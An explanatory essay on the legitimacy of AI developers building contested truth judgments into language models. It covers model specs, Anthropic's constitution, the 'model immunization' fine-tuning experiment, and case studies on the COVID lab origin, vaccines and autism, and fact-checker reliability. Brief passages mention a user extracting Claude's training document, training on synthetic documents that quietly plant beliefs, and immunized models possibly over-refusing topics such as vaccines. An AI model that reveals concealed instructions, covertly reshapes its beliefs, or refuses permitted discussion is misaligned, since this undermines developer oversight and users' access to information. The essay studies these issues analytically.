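# Who decides what AI models treat as false? The political legitimacy of building contested truth judgments into widely used models

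## What does it mean to build a truth judgment into an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. More than a billion people use products like these, and many ask about medicine, history and politics.

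Developers make a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous collection of text well, much of it from the web. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false at this stage. Claims that appear often in the collection tend to appear often in the output, so the raw model reproduces common errors along with common knowledge. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write sample answers, people or other models rate the new model's answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. Written rules often guide the rating. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote short character traits for the model and rewarded answers that came closer to them. One trait is trying to answer so that nobody could identify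 the speaker as a conservative or a liberal.

A company can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, which is instructions placed before every conversation. Anthropic reports that its system prompt substantially affects Claude's political answers, though some answers don't follow it. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the change affects only the product that uses it. Post-training alters the model itself, so its effects carry over into products that other firms build on it.

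A truth judgment is a decision, by people or by a process they set up, that a model should treat a claim as true, false or unsettled. Many of the errors models make involve no such decision. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas 2024), a report on a meeting of 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, lists three causes of accidental falsehood: incorrect training data, outdated training data, and "hallucination", where a model generates a plausible but baseless statement from patterns in language. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle has probably made an error of this sort. But if it reliably denies that vaccines cause autism, even when the user pushes back, somebody probably wanted that answer or a rule that produces it.

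A developer can list particular claims for the model to reject, called designated falsehoods, or write a general rule about evidence without looking at individual claims. Model immunization, which means fine-tuning a model on false claims that carry a "false" label and a correction, starts from such a list. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, mostly takes the second approach. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. A model that follows this rule will reject the vaccine claim without anyone at the company having to make a decision about vaccines.

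OpenAI has since replaced that version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found them philosophically and practically similar. The 2025 wording is still a useful guide to how a developer sorts claims.

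"Treat as false" also needs defining, because a model that rejects a claim in one conversation may argue for it in the next. The honesty rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, cover only sincere assertions. Claude may write a one-sided essay on request, or explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that users and developers can override, but only by explicit instruction. A truth judgment therefore determines how the model answers a sincere question when nobody has instructed it otherwise. The person asking may not know about such an instruction, as OpenAI conceded in its example of a business customer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action.

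### Four kinds of claim

"The Earth is round" is a settled fact, supported by many independent kinds of evidence. OpenAI used "Is the Earth flat?" as its example of a factual question. Some people still believe the Earth is flat, so "settled" cannot mean that nobody disagrees.

Large studies in several countries have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and found none. On this evidence, the claim that vaccines cause autism is false, and the matter is settled. The claim is still contested, because a sizeable part of the public believes it or is unsure. A claim is contested if informed people, or large parts of the public, disagree about it at the time of the judgment, even if the evidence has settled whether it is true.

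A smaller, technical difficulty is that studies can limit how large an effect might be, but they cannot prove that no child was ever affected, so a cautious writer can always find wording that leaves the possibility open. Should a model use that wording? OpenAI told its models to avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualification" where no valid opposing perspective exists. The models could explain that a theory has no factual support, but they were not to try to persuade the user.

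"COVID-19 came from a laboratory" is a disputed fact. One account of the virus's origin is right, but the records and samples that might settle the question are missing, and scientists and intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions. The claim can also mean several things, including that researchers engineered the virus or that a natural virus infected a researcher who was collecting or studying it, and the evidence bears differently on each. A developer who labels the whole claim "false" because the engineering account looks weak has rejected the other account without examining it. Labelling the claim "unsettled" is also a truth judgment, because it implies that more than one answer deserves consideration. Anyone who thinks the evidence already favours one origin will regard that as a mistake.

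A third kind mixes fact and value, such as the claim that systemic racism explains a gap in average test scores. The size of the gap can be measured. How much of it comes from family income, schooling or discrimination is a hard factual question. Whether a rule that treats everyone alike but leaves one group worse off should count as racism depends on what one thinks fairness requires.

OpenAI included an example close to this one. A user asks for results on the SAT, the American college admissions test, broken down by ethnicity and by parents' education. In the approved answer, the model gives the 2024 averages (such as 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students) and adds that the differences reflect a complex interplay of factors, including socioeconomic status and access to quality education. OpenAI marked a refusal to answer as a violation. The averages are plain reporting, but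 the added sentence makes a causal claim. The claim is mild and many researchers would accept it, but it names two causes and leaves out others that some readers would put first. It would be hard to write such a sentence without taking some view of the dispute.

"Euthanasia should be legal" is a pure value claim, or close to it. No observation could show it to be true, although part of the argument over euthanasia is about a factual question, how often safeguards fail in the countries that allow it. For moral questions like this, OpenAI told its models to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. It made an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that these are wrong. Few people will dispute those two examples, but OpenAI decided which moral questions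 are open and which are closed, and other people might draw the line elsewhere.

Anthropic sorts claims by a different test. It asks Claude to represent several perspectives wherever "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", which applies the same standard to facts and values. It therefore matters whose consensus counts, because sorting a claim as settled or contested often determines the answer Claude gives. Claude would flatly deny the vaccine claim if the test meant consensus among epidemiologists, but would give a balanced survey of opinion if it meant consensus among the general public.

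### What "true" means in practice

Developers have to check a model's answers against something available to them, usually the evidence, expert opinion, or raters' scores, because they cannot compare the answers directly with the world.

Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence in a claim should match the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind it, even when this puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies. This protects against errors by those bodies, but it also leaves Claude to weigh the evidence with whatever habits it acquired in training.

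Agreement with experts is easier to check, since a developer can look up what a medical academy has published. OpenAI's phrase "reliable sources" is closer to this standard. But OpenAI also told its models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support rise and fall together for most claims, but they may not for a contested one.

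Raters matter because the common form of post-training adjusts a model to increase a rater's score, or a prediction of that score. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contract workers. A rater who isn't a virologist may well reward an answer about the origin of COVID-19 because it sounds right. Raters also disagree with each other. When Anthropic had people grade pairs of political answers, they agreed 85% of the time. Two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed 92% of the time on whether pairs of answers were even-handed. The test measured even-handedness, not truth. The higher figure shows only that the AI graders were more consistent, and two models that learned from similar text could share the same mistakes.

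All three standards give the same answer on the shape of the Earth. On vaccines and autism, the evidence and the experts agree, but raters from the general public might not. Experts are divided on the laboratory question, and on the test-score gap the answer depends a good deal on whether the developer asks economists or sociologists. On euthanasia, raters can do little more than vote for the view they prefer.

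Friedl and Nicholas call the search for shared criteria of truthfulness "complex, subjective, and political". That description seems too strong for claims about the Earth but about right for claims about the test-score gap. More capable models will not remove the difficulty, at least where values are involved. OpenAI concedes that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer", and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make.

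### Accuracy, lawfulness and legitimacy

Suppose a company trains its model to reject the claim that vaccines cause autism. One critic might object that the company has the science wrong, another that it has broken the law, and a third that it had no business deciding the matter for everyone who uses the model. These objections call for different replies, though people often confuse them. Epidemiologists can answer the first, which is about accuracy, and a court can answer the second, which is about lawfulness. The third is about legitimacy, the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it.

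Accuracy, lawfulness and legitimacy can each come without the others. A jury that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial has made an inaccurate decision that is lawful and, on most views, legitimate. Suppose a chief executive has the company's model treat the laboratory origin of COVID-19 as false because talk of it is bad for business in China. The answer might be accurate, and an American court would probably find nothing unlawful in it, but users would have little reason to accept it on the executive's word. If Congress ordered every model to reject the vaccine claim, the content would be accurate but the order would be very vulnerable to legal challenge. Participants in the meeting that Friedl and Nicholas describe expected any intervention that dictated standards or sources for identifying misinformation to face significant First Amendment challenges.

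The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It restrains federal, state and local government, and it does not restrain private companies. A company that decides for itself to train its model to reject a claim does not violate the First Amendment, whatever the claim is and however poor the company's reasons are. A user who holds the rejected view has no First Amendment case against the company. (Matters change if officials pushed the company into it.)

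This rule answers an objection about lawfulness, but people arguing about online speech often treat it as settling the whole discussion. A newspaper that buries a story to please an advertiser has broken no law either, and its readers may still fairly complain. The rule applies only to government partly because government, unlike a newspaper, can fine and imprison people, and they cannot easily leave. The rule does not establish how much of that reasoning applies to a company whose model answers hundreds of millions of people.

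AI companies can fairly say that they cannot avoid making truth judgments. A model asked about vaccines and autism has to respond somehow, and OpenAI argued that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda". Newspapers and encyclopedias also make truth judgments every day without anyone asking them for a mandate.

Anthropic warns that because Claude talks with a great many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It tells Claude to judge whether someone's power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power is accountable to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether it is exercised openly. None of these tests depends on whether the power belongs to a government.

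The companies' own truth judgments meet the same tests unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their main rules, though Anthropic says it may use some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them broadly. OpenAI lets any employee propose a change to the Model Spec and says public feedback led to many revisions, but a group drawn from the company's own departments gives final approval.

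## How do developers train a model to reject a designated falsehood?

The most direct method is model immunization, which trains a model on a list of labelled falsehoods. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, first posted May 2025, later revised) proposes making it a routine stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic say they steer their models by other means, mainly written rules and the ranking of answers. Immunization is still a good place to start because somebody had to put each claim on the list, which makes its truth judgments easy to find.

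### Model immunization, step by step

The name comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people who encounter a weakened version of a misleading argument can become better at resisting the full version. Raza and colleagues apply the idea to language models by showing them labeled falsehoods paired with corrections. The resemblance is loose, because the model undergoes ordinary fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to correct the falsehood than to agree with it.

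Curators collect false claims from fact-checking organisations, debunking databases and lists of known hoaxes, and use a program to generate more where the collection has gaps. Reviewers mark each claim "this is false" and attach a correction. For the claim that vaccines cause autism, the correction might cite the studies that found no link. During training, the developer penalises the model for repeating or endorsing the claim and rewards it for giving the correction or refusing to engage. Without the labels, training on the same claims would teach the model to repeat them.

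For the same reason, the developer stores the claims separately, so that no system can retrieve them as facts. The developer also logs each claim's source, how reviewers verified it and where it was used.

The developer then mixes the false claims into the fine-tuning data, where they make up 5–10% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). Too small a share has no measurable effect, and too large a share could teach the model to produce misinformation. The developer spreads the claims throughout fine-tuning, then tests the model on falsehoods it has seen and on new ones that resemble them.

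After release, the developer watches for new false stories and trains the model to reject them in "booster" updates. Raza and colleagues leave open how often a model would need these. Boosters look like the riskiest part of the scheme, because a company that wants to stop a rumour in its first week has to judge it before much of the evidence is available.

### What the experiment found

Raza and colleagues gathered 1,611 false claims from LIAR (a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers), Health Feedback (a network of scientists who check health claims), and the fact-checkers at Snopes and the news agency AFP. They mixed these with 30,609 true question-and-answer pairs, so about one example in twenty was false. They then fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, four small open models (models anyone can download and modify) that are old as of late 2026.

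The average score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, so the models still got nearly half the questions wrong. On a second test of 200 false claims held out of training, the original models rejected 45.8% on average and the immunized models 76.0%. Llama-3-8B did best, at 82.5%, and Phi-3-mini worst, at 68.0%. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell by only half a point on average.

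The team also varied the dose for Mistral-7B:

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit comes by 5%. Going from 10% to 20% adds almost nothing, and at 20% the MMLU score is 3.2 points below the original model's. The top row shows the original model, and the team reported no run with the true pairs alone, so some of the improvement could come from fine-tuning in general. But rejection rises steadily with the percentage, which suggests that the false claims caused much of the improvement.

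The method does what it is designed to do, at least on small models. Whether a company should use it on contested claims depends partly on side effects that these averages don't measure.

### Effects beyond the list

In a further experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model on health misinformation only. It then rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They interpret this as partial transfer, meaning that the model had learned something about how misinformation sounds and applied it to subjects this training did not cover.

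The researchers gave no figures for how many political claims the same model rejected before training, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it started near the 45.8% that the four untreated models averaged on the mixed set, health training raised its rejection rate for political claims by about 16 points. The researchers welcome this effect because nobody can list every falsehood, but it makes the list harder to vet. A panel of doctors could approve every health claim in the training set and, without knowing it, change how the model answers questions about elections. Reading the list would not reveal the change, so somebody would have to test the model on subjects the list leaves out.

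Raza and colleagues argue that immunization should teach a model to recognise the style of misinformation as well as its content. They describe six telltale patterns, including hedged assertions, such as "Some experts believe", and false balance, such as "While most scientists say X, others argue Y".

People use such phrases to make nonsense sound credible, but an honest account of the origin of COVID-19 also needs them because experts disagree. A model that learned to treat the phrasing as suspect could become worse at describing open disputes, where careful hedging is most useful. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens. The team trained on claims and corrections without tagging the patterns, and none of the reported tests involved an unsettled question.

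### Rejecting true claims

The rejection test used only false claims, so a model that rejected every statement would have scored 100%. The TruthfulQA and MMLU results make such blanket rejection unlikely, since a model has to give or pick correct answers to do well on them. But they do not show how often an immunized model rejects true statements that sound like misinformation, such as the fact that the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease.

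Nobody has measured how often an immunized model rejects true claims, and that rate makes a large difference. Suppose users put 1,000 claims to the model and 100 of them are false. At the average rate in the experiment, it rejects 76 of the false ones. If it also rejected 10% of the true ones, a figure invented for illustration, it would reject 90 true claims.

| | Model rejects | Model does not reject | Total |
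|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

The model rejects 166 claims, and 90 of them are true, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. True claims outnumber false ones nine to one, so even a small error rate on true claims produces many mistakes. If the model wrongly rejected only 1% of true claims, the published figure could still be 76%, but only 9 of its 85 rejections would be mistakes, which many people would accept.

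Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, even for teaching. They leave measuring this over-refusal to future work.

### The authors' safeguards

Raza and colleagues propose five principles for governing the method. The first, transparency, requires developers to log every false statement they use, so that an auditor can trace it from its source to the finished model. The second, no promotion of false content, allows developers to use falsehoods only as examples of what to reject. The third, alignment with human values, restricts the list of falsehoods to clearly discredited claims on which there is broad consensus, and calls for extra human oversight of contested ones. The fourth, preventing abuse, requires developers to publish their methods and use fact-checks that anyone can verify, which separates immunization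 from secretly poisoning a model. The fifth, continuous accountability, requires developers to let the public report failures and to correct the list in response.

These principles would improve on a secret list, but four of the five concern how to handle a claim once it is listed. Only the principle about human values addresses which claims belong on the list, and it does not specify who provides the extra oversight or what the overseers should do when they disagree. The authors admit that people sometimes contest what counts as misinformation, that "edge cases abound", and that they have not resolved the matter.

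The researchers say they focus on empirically debunked claims with broad scientific consensus, yet one of their three kinds of source is a collection of political statements. Scientists have no consensus on many of the things politicians say about each other's records. For those claims, the training label is the fact-checker's verdict, so the model learns any mistakes the fact-checker made.

### Other routes into a model

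Developers first choose the model's training data. If they exclude websites that promote the vaccine claim, the model becomes less likely to produce it. The engineers who write the filter decide what to exclude, and they often judge whole sites or types of text, so they remove true statements along with false ones. Raza and colleagues consider filtering a weak defence, because a model trained without examples of a falsehood has not learned to reject it when a user brings it up.

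Raters influence the model less directly, and they respond to helpfulness and tone as well as truth. Raza and colleagues propose immunization partly because these other qualities dilute the signal about truth. The raters decide each comparison, but the company recruits them and writes their instructions. Recruiting a more representative group has limited benefit. The researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock argue that even a broad cross-section of society is likely to pass on the assumptions of its own time. Three American nonprofits, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), quote them in joint comments to a federal regulator.

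A company can also have a model rate responses using written rules. One such rule from Anthropic (2023) favours the response with "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Another favours the response "most grounded in facts". A rater could satisfy both rules on euthanasia, but they conflict on whether vaccines cause autism, so the answer the model learns there depends on which rule counts for more.

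Written rules have since grown into long public documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out five levels of authority for instructions. Root rules come only from the document itself, and no message can override them. System rules can also be set or changed by OpenAI's own messages, and its customers and users cannot override them either. Instructions from developers, which here means the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and even hints in the conversation can override them. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version.

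The rules about truth rank fairly low in this order. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" as user-level rules in the February 2025 version, so explicit instructions can override them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company defers to other people's instructions. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a fair reason to let people override the defaults, but OpenAI still has to choose those defaults.

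OpenAI keeps adjusting those choices. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because people often put claims inside questions, as in Raza and colleagues' example, "When did the government admit the cover-up?" Replying with a date accepts that there was a cover-up, and correcting the user rejects that claim even though the user never asked whether it was true. The government did eventually apologise for the syphilis study, so the correct response depends on which case the user means.

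Rules like these settle easy cases better than hard ones. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 document have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. OpenAI wants its more capable models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. The rules are also only a target for training, and models can fall short of them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had plenty of room to improve. A model's answer on a contested claim may therefore depend as much on the training data and the raters as on the rules.

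Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* adds that Claude itself constructs many kinds of this data. Anthropic's staff wrote the rule about giving several perspectives where consensus is lacking, but a model may supply many of the examples that show when it is lacking. If the current Claude wrongly treats a question as settled, it could pass the mistake on to the next model.

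Outsiders could not read these instructions at first. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. The document was not in the model's system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and published the full constitution in January 2026. The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic had already made public.

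According to the law professor Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Claude's constitution offers little detail on how Anthropic uses it in training. Shany also finds it unclear what sources Anthropic's more specific guidelines draw on. Those guidelines can cover matters such as where to draw lines on medical advice, so they could easily contain truth judgments. Some of Anthropic's models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution. Other companies now publish similar documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one.

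Synthetic documents can teach a model particular beliefs as well as general rules. To make a model reject a claim, a developer could have another model write thousands of news stories, textbook passages and forum posts that assume the claim is false, and then train the first model on them. The model would absorb that assumption much as it absorbs everything else in pre-training. Whoever instructs the writing model decides whether to treat the claim as false, and the technique does not require that judgment to be correct. Immunization labels its falsehoods, but these documents look like any other text, so an auditor looking for a list of designated falsehoods might find only articles and posts.

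The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, since one employee with the right access can add a sentence telling the model to treat a claim as false. Mistakes spread just as quickly. In 2025, changes to the prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok led to notorious answers. OpenAI notes that even businesses building on its models may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain. Some companies publish their prompts, which at least lets outsiders compare versions.

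When a model can search for information, the company can also choose which sources it searches. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November option for healthcare businesses, in which OpenAI's models search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. The people who compile the index decide what counts as evidence, and a claim with no support in the index will tend to look unsupported in the answer. Users can open and read the citations, which the other routes rarely allow, but they cannot so easily notice a study that the index left out.

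### Is there an unaltered model to go back to?

People who dislike a model's answers sometimes ask the company to remove the bias and leave the facts. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, proposed a policy against the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on legal grounds, but they first made the technical argument that developers have no unaltered version of a model to restore.

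The groups accept that accuracy makes sense for some AI systems. A program that diagnoses disease from scans is right or wrong about each patient, and doctors can check. A single statement by a language model can also be accurate or inaccurate. But the groups consider it incoherent to call a model's behaviour as a whole accurate, just as it would be to call a search engine's ranking accurate, because a question can have countless acceptable answers. In the strict technical sense, an accurate language model matches the patterns of the text it learned from, including popular mistakes.

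The raw model that comes out of pre-training is the most obvious candidate for an unaltered model, but even it reflects its developers' choices, because they selected its training text. The groups point out that raw models behave strangely and are useless for many tasks. A raw model may not stop when it reaches the end of an answer. Turning one into an assistant requires deciding which answers are better, and no mechanical procedure can do that without human preferences.

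This seems right, and it applies to both officials and companies. An official who demands an unbiased model has to specify whose data, raters and rules would produce it. A company cannot excuse an answer by claiming that the model only reflects its data, because the company picked the data. Adding context does not avoid the problem either. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

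But this doesn't make all choices equally good, or a company's tampering with its model impossible to detect. A mapmaker has to choose a scale and a projection and leave most things out, but a map that puts Paris in Spain is still wrong. The vaccine claim is false whatever training data a developer uses. Where the evidence is good, critics can check a model's answer against it and don't need a neutral model for comparison.

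Critics can also compare a model with its earlier version, as Raza and colleagues did when they measured rejection before and after immunization. If a chatbot called the laboratory origin of COVID-19 unsettled in March and false in April, with no new evidence in between, users could fairly ask what had changed, even if nobody could say what a perfectly neutral answer would be.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scores answers for five kinds of bias, including expressing personal opinions and covering the sides unequally. The company's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI chose the definition of objectivity, so the result will not persuade someone who rejects that definition. But because OpenAI published the definition,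 people can hold the company to it.

The choices also differ in how specific they are. A developer who adds an encyclopedia to the training data affects thousands of answers without having any particular one in mind, while a manager who puts a claim on a rejection list because an advertiser dislikes it knows which answer will change. Users have good reason to demand a fuller explanation from the manager than from the developer, and it isn't enough for the manager to reply that every model involves choices.

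## How often do authoritative judgments of falsehood turn out wrong?

Most lists of claims judged false come from fact-checkers, who rely on scientists and public agencies. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often any of these sources wrongly call a claim false, partly because only a better authority could check their judgments. Some individual errors are well documented, however, and researchers have measured how often fact-checkers agree with one another.

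On February 8, 2021, Facebook said it would start removing posts that made any of a list of claims, including that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines cause autism. It dropped the ban on the first claim after 107 days. Scientists still reject the second as firmly as they did then, although the US government has changed its wording on it.

### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

*An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a running notice by Facebook's vice president for integrity, announced a ban on claims that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Facebook had consulted leading health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), and called the claims "debunked". Enforcement began immediately, and people who kept sharing the claims could lose their accounts.

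Fact-checkers had already reached a similar verdict. PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020) rejected a television guest's claim that the virus was created in a laboratory. On May 17, 2021, PolitiFact removed the article from its database. The article's sources had included researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated, which other experts now disputed. In a note, the editors changed their assessment to "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". They added a similar note to an earlier article, *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020).

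Facebook lifted its ban nine days later, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. Fox Business' *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* linked the decision to calls from President Biden and other officials for further investigation. Officials were also pressing platforms to remove pandemic posts in this period. No discovery had settled the question in the meantime, but more experts had said publicly that it was open. On May 14, eighteen scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable.

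Some officials had doubts much earlier. According to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, gave the two theories equal weight in May 2020, nine months before the ban. The assessment was secret, so Facebook and the fact-checkers could not have taken it into account.

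American intelligence agencies still disagree. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023) reported that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with "low confidence" and without any new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's June 2026 release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats the leak as established and accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of suppressing the truth about it.

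Virologists are much less divided, and most favour an animal origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies in *Science* which found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the studies, put the odds of this pattern arising by coincidence after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000. He had signed the May 2021 letter asking for both theories to be investigated. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

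The most thorough official review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an international group of scientists. The group judged an animal origin the best supported hypothesis. It could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it had not seen the staff health records and safety documents that WHO had requested from China. WHO (2025) added that China had also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. In 2026, 23 of the group's original 27 members repeated the main conclusion in a *Nature* comment, which is excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

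The exact claim Facebook banned was probably false. The WHO group found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation, and in 2023 almost all the American agencies judged that the virus had not been genetically engineered. Facebook's mistake was to treat the claim as one that experts had disproved. The researchers PolitiFact relied on had made a stronger version of the same mistake. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later pointed to a 2017 dissertation by a student at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which showed that standard cloning techniques left no trace in viruses of this family. The lack of visible tampering was therefore weaker evidence of natural origin than it had seemed.

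The wording was also easy to misapply. A moderator in a hurry could extend a ban on claims that the virus was "man-made" to posts about a laboratory accident with a natural virus. A model trained to reject the "man-made" claim could make the same mistake.

### Vaccines and autism

Public doubt about vaccines has lasted far longer than the argument over the Wuhan laboratory, so researchers have had time to test the claim that vaccines cause autism. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) cites dozens of high-quality studies, covering millions of people over nearly three decades, that found no causal link. One of the largest, by Anders Hviid and colleagues in 2019, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark. Children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had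 not. The margin of error ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with an increase of about 2% at most.

For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, said on its website that research showed no link between vaccines and autism. It changed the page on November 19, 2025. According to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025), the CDC now called "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* notes that the CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

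The Danish study covers only one vaccine, which children usually get after their first birthday, as a defender of the new wording could fairly point out. But the 2013 CDC study cited on the old page covered all the vaccines children received in their first two years, by counting the ingredients that provoke an immune response, and it also found no association with autism. The larger problem with the new wording is its standard of proof, which no statement of the form "X does not cause Y" could meet. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports that researchers in the field considered it false to suggest that the question is open.

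The judgment of falsehood held up in this case, although the CDC stopped endorsing it. An agency's position is easy to look up, but an election can change it. A model set up to follow the CDC would have had to start calling the claim that vaccines cause autism unsettled in November 2025, even though the scientists who study autism had not changed their minds.

### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

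If two fact-checkers give opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one is wrong. But agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove that they are right, because they could all make the same mistake.

Fact-checkers agree well on plain falsehoods. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After the researchers allowed for minor differences between the two rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by politicians. The two outlets seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in the "half true" range. The two studies' findings are compatible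 because many of the claims on Snopes are rumours and hoaxes, while politicians more often exaggerate a real figure.

This suggests that a list of designated falsehoods should include only claims rated at the bottom of the scale. Adding claims rated "mostly false" would make the list longer, but a second fact-checker might well have disagreed with those ratings.

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler raised a more basic objection in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). Fact-checkers choose statements that look interesting or doubtful instead of sampling at random, so a tally of their verdicts cannot show who lies more. Uscinski and Butler also complained that fact-checkers split one statement into several facts or merge several into one, and rate predictions and causal claims as if the answers could be looked up. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology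 of Fact-Checking* (2015) that they had condemned a whole practice because of its weaker examples, and that separate organisations usually reach consistent verdicts on the same claim.

Amazeen's argument is stronger for single verdicts. If a fact-checker correctly identifies a hoax, it doesn't matter why they chose to check it. But Amazeen's reply doesn't answer the objection when verdicts are collected into a training list. All 1,611 entries could be correct, and a model trained on them could still become more likely to treat one party's claims as false than the other's, if the fact-checkers had scrutinized that party more.

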